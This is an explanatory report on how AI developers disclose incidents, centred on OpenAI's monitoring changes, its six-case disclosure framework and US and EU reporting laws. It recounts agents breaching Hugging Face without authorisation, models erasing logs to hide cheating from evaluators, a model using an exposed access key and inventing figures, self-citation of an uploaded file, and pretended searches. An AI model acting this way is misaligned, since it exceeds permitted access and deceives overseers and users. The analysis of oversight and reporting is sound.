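OpenAI admitted the day after the researchers' report that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports that OpenAI made the admission only after a Reuters story and did not immediately explain why it had waited. OpenAI said the industry lacked a clear standard for reporting unintended behaviour in training and testing. That was true, but a company can describe an incident without one, as Hugging Face had done in July.

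### OpenAI's new monitoring

OpenAI is extending its chain-of-thought monitors and aims to cover all work in which a model is connected to tools. It also aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

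The last rule addresses what went wrong in June and July better than the extra monitoring does. Alerts had already reached people, who investigated and then let the tests continue or restart, but under the new rule uncertainty is a reason to stop the tests.

This rule could be hard to keep. Suppose the monitor examines ten million runs a day and wrongly sends a serious alert for one in every 100,000. Staff would receive 100 false alerts a day, or about one every 14 minutes, and each could interrupt an experiment. They might then dismiss alerts more quickly or raise the threshold for sending them. OpenAI has not published a false alarm rate for this system, so outsiders cannot tell how close it is to this problem.

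OpenAI claims that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is probably true. But OpenAI improved its graders' ability to detect such behaviour after studying it, so the result is weak evidence that the monitor would catch the next incident, which may look different.

### Six reports and three deadlines

On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a set of voluntary rules, together with reports on six cases. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI's admission that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". The company had often waited until it could put several cases in one report or describe them in a new model's system card.

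Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives discovery dates for the six cases, which show how long disclosure could take. OpenAI discovered at least two on 25 May, 114 days before it published them. In one, a model used somebody's exposed access key without permission to look for a county's earnings figures, failed to get them, and invented figures that it attributed to the source. OpenAI discovered another case on 9 July and a third on 9 August, 69 and 38 days before publication.

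Detection may have taken even longer in another of the cases from 25 May. An unreleased model had correctly worked out which lakes exceeded a certain size. When asked for a citation, it uploaded its own file to the internet and cited that. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes a very similar case from October 2025. If the two cases are the same, detection took about seven months.

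The framework sorts future cases into three groups. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish cases that need little further work within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, including those where OpenAI may have to notify someone outside the company, have no fixed deadline. Varghese reports in *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* that the Hugging Face attack would have belonged in this last group.

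The public would therefore have a promised date for the simplest incidents but not for the most serious. Complex cases take longer to explain, so a short first notice with details to follow would work for most of them. OpenAI, for example, announced its role in the Hugging Face attack one day after discovering it and published the full technical report five weeks later.

Any employee can flag a case under the framework, but OpenAI's technical staff decide whether to publish it. The six reports describe individual incidents, such as a model uploading a file to create its own source, and OpenAI warns that they do not show how often such behaviour occurs.

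Outside investigators could check more if they had more access. METR, which examined the Hugging Face incident with Redwood Research, has described what a thorough investigation would need. According to The Decoder, this includes being able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search training data for similar incidents. Anthropic gave the outside researchers in its pilot study much less access; they could not open any conversations. Runs in a hacking test contain fewer personal disclosures than ordinary chats, so privacy is a weaker reason to refuse access to them.

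### What the law requires

American law has no general requirement to disclose dangerous behaviour by an AI model. Merken and Scarcella explain that a publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was publicly traded that summer. All 50 states require companies to notify people when certain kinds of personal information leak, but the Medicare agent apparently took no such information. A company that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear obligation to tell anyone if no data leaks and no consumer or investor is harmed.

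Information about the Hugging Face attack was patchy. The National (2026) asked on 23 July whether OpenAI had told the American authorities about the attack. The FBI declined to comment, and OpenAI and the White House cyber office had not replied.

California, New York and the European Union have begun to require reports from the largest developers. The source for New York is Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

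| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty starts | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025 |
| Report goes to | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, a new office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office of the European Commission |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Imminent danger of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |

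In California, the reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident. In New York, it starts when the company determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts that give it reasonable grounds to believe so. Without the second condition, a company could postpone its deadline by continuing to investigate. Members of the public will also be able to report suspected incidents in New York, and a company can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has a similar law that also requires independent audits of compliance, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

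The EU's rule applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most powerful ones. A voluntary code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, turns the AI Act's vague wording into deadlines for a first report: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

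Most of this information is confidential. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. From January 2027 the state must publish an annual summary without names, which should show how many reports it received but won't help much in finding out whether a particular model failed. The EU also keeps its reports confidential. Regulators have some reason for this, since a detailed account of an attack could help someone repeat it, and companies may write more frankly if competitors can't read their reports.

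If the Medicare breach had qualified under both laws and both had been in force, a company that discovered it on 12 August would have had to report it to New York by 15 August and to California by 27 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, after both dates. But the reports would have gone to state officials, and neither deadline requires the company to tell the owner of the system its agent entered.

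None of these deadlines would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI found the breach. A law that penalises late reports but not late discovery gives a careless company a small advantage, because the company cannot miss the deadline for reporting an incident it has not noticed. Regulators could reduce this advantage by requiring developers to search their logs regularly.

### Which cases would count

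A deadline is useful only if the law covers the incident. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as one of four things:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes harm. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
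- A model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader. It includes cases where an AI system directly or indirectly led to a death or serious harm to someone's health. The next table applies the two definitions to the earlier cases as if each had occurred where and when the law applied. The answers are based on a plain reading of the texts, and a court or regulator might disagree.

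| Case | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| The flattering ChatGPT update | No | Only if it led to serious harm |
| Claude's degraded answers | No | No |
| GPT-5.1's pretended searches | No | No |
| Invented citations | No | Unlikely |
| The bromide poisoning | No | Possibly |
| Adam Raine's death | Probably not | Possibly |
| The Hugging Face attack | Arguable | Arguable |
| The Medicare breach | Probably not | Probably not |

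The bromide poisoning injured a man, but OpenAI had not lost control of ChatGPT in any ordinary sense when the chatbot gave him a list of chemicals. GPT-5.1's pretended searches were deceptive, but they misled users and hardly suggested a greater risk of catastrophe. Even under the EU's wider definition, the developer could report a poisoning or a death only after learning of it and suspecting that its model had contributed.

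The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so it could qualify in California only under the fourth heading of the definition. According to OpenAI's technical report, models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs or message logs to hide their cheating from the evaluator. The tests were designed to measure hacking ability, not to provoke deception, so this part of the definition might apply. It is more debatable whether the attack showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI called it the first known case in which a group of automated agents acted offensively without authorisation.

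In Europe, the code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches seems to fit the attack better, but OpenAI could argue that it did not apply. The AI Act exempts much research and testing done before a model is on the market, and an unreleased model did most of the damage.

These definitions exclude nearly all the failures most users are likely to encounter. This is partly deliberate, because an office that received reports of every wrong answer could do nothing useful with them. But the laws also exclude harm that is small for each person and affects many people, such as a model flattering hundreds of millions of users for a few weeks.

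The American rules may change soon. Hoefer recounts that after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the White House's Super Intelligence Force declared that developers must immediately disclose incidents and repair any harm, and it put an official in charge of designing a reporting process. Anthropic has sent members of Congress a draft bill under which developers would report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that the bill would override some state laws on incident reporting. One national procedure would be simpler for companies, but if it replaced New York's 72-hour deadline with a longer one, officials there would learn of some incidents later. Australia's government is also considering a mandatory reporting scheme, and OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome one.

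Models that anyone can download are a harder problem for all these schemes. Matias and Zhang argue for independent incident reporting partly because University of Toronto researchers showed in June that such models could power a worm, a program that spreads itself from one device to another. The developers of such models receive no logs, so a legal duty to report what they discover would produce very few reports.

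### Lists made from the news

Two public collections try to record AI incidents of every kind. At the AI Incident Database, volunteers and editors gather reports, mainly news articles, and group those that describe the same event. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find and classify incidents in news coverage. The OECD monitor can process many more articles than the database but relies less on human judgement.

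Both collections depend on journalists finding out first. The Medicare breach happened in June, but neither collection could have taken it from the news before late September. A chart that counted incidents by the date of the first article would show a surge in September 2026, although many of the events were months older. A chart by the date of the event would be more accurate, but it would show too few incidents in the latest months, as happens with Charlotin's database of court cases.

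Researchers can sometimes estimate how many cases two incomplete lists have missed, using a method called capture–recapture. Biologists developed it to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later count how many fish in a second catch are marked. With lists of incidents, the cases that appear on both lists correspond to the marked fish in the second catch.

Suppose one list contains 200 incidents, another contains 150, and 30 appear on both. The first list includes 30 of the second list's 150, or 20%. If it includes the same share of all incidents, then its 200 entries are 20% of the total:

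total = 200 × 150 / 30 = 1,000

The two lists together contain 320 different incidents, so about 680 would be missing from both. With an overlap of only 30, chance alone means the true total could reasonably be anywhere from about 700 to 1,300.

A more serious problem is that the calculation assumes the lists are independent. Imagine that there really were 1,000 incidents, but newspapers reported only 300 of them, and both lists choose their entries at random from those 300. The first list then contains two-thirds of the reported incidents, so it should include about 100 of the second list's 150. The formula now gives:

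total = 200 × 150 / 100 = 300

The method correctly estimates the number of incidents in the newspapers but misses the other 700. Nothing in the lists would reveal the mistake, and their large overlap would make both look nearly complete.

The formula can also overestimate the total. If one list specialises in break-ins by agents and the other in false medical advice, they may share only ten entries, and the formula will give an estimate of 3,000 incidents. The estimate also rises when editors fail to notice that both lists include the same case. One list's editors might file the July attack under OpenAI and the other's under Hugging Face, and a program that compared titles would count it as two incidents.

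A more independent second list would help, and confidential reports to a regulator could provide one, since a company may report an incident that no journalist knows about. But neither these reports nor newspapers can include a breach that both the developer and the victim missed.

Drug safety researchers have a better way to estimate how many incidents go unreported. Doctors report only some of the side effects they see to regulators. To estimate what share they report, researchers can follow every patient who takes a drug at a few hospitals. If they find 200 cases of a side effect and doctors there had reported only ten, the reporting rate is 5%, so 1,000 reports nationwide would suggest about 20,000 cases.

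Independent investigators could randomly sample a company's AI agent runs that had access to outside systems, count the incidents, and check how many the company had already found and disclosed. This comparison is easier for drugs because prescriptions record who took what and when. An agent's logs can record its actions just as precisely, but only the developer can open them.
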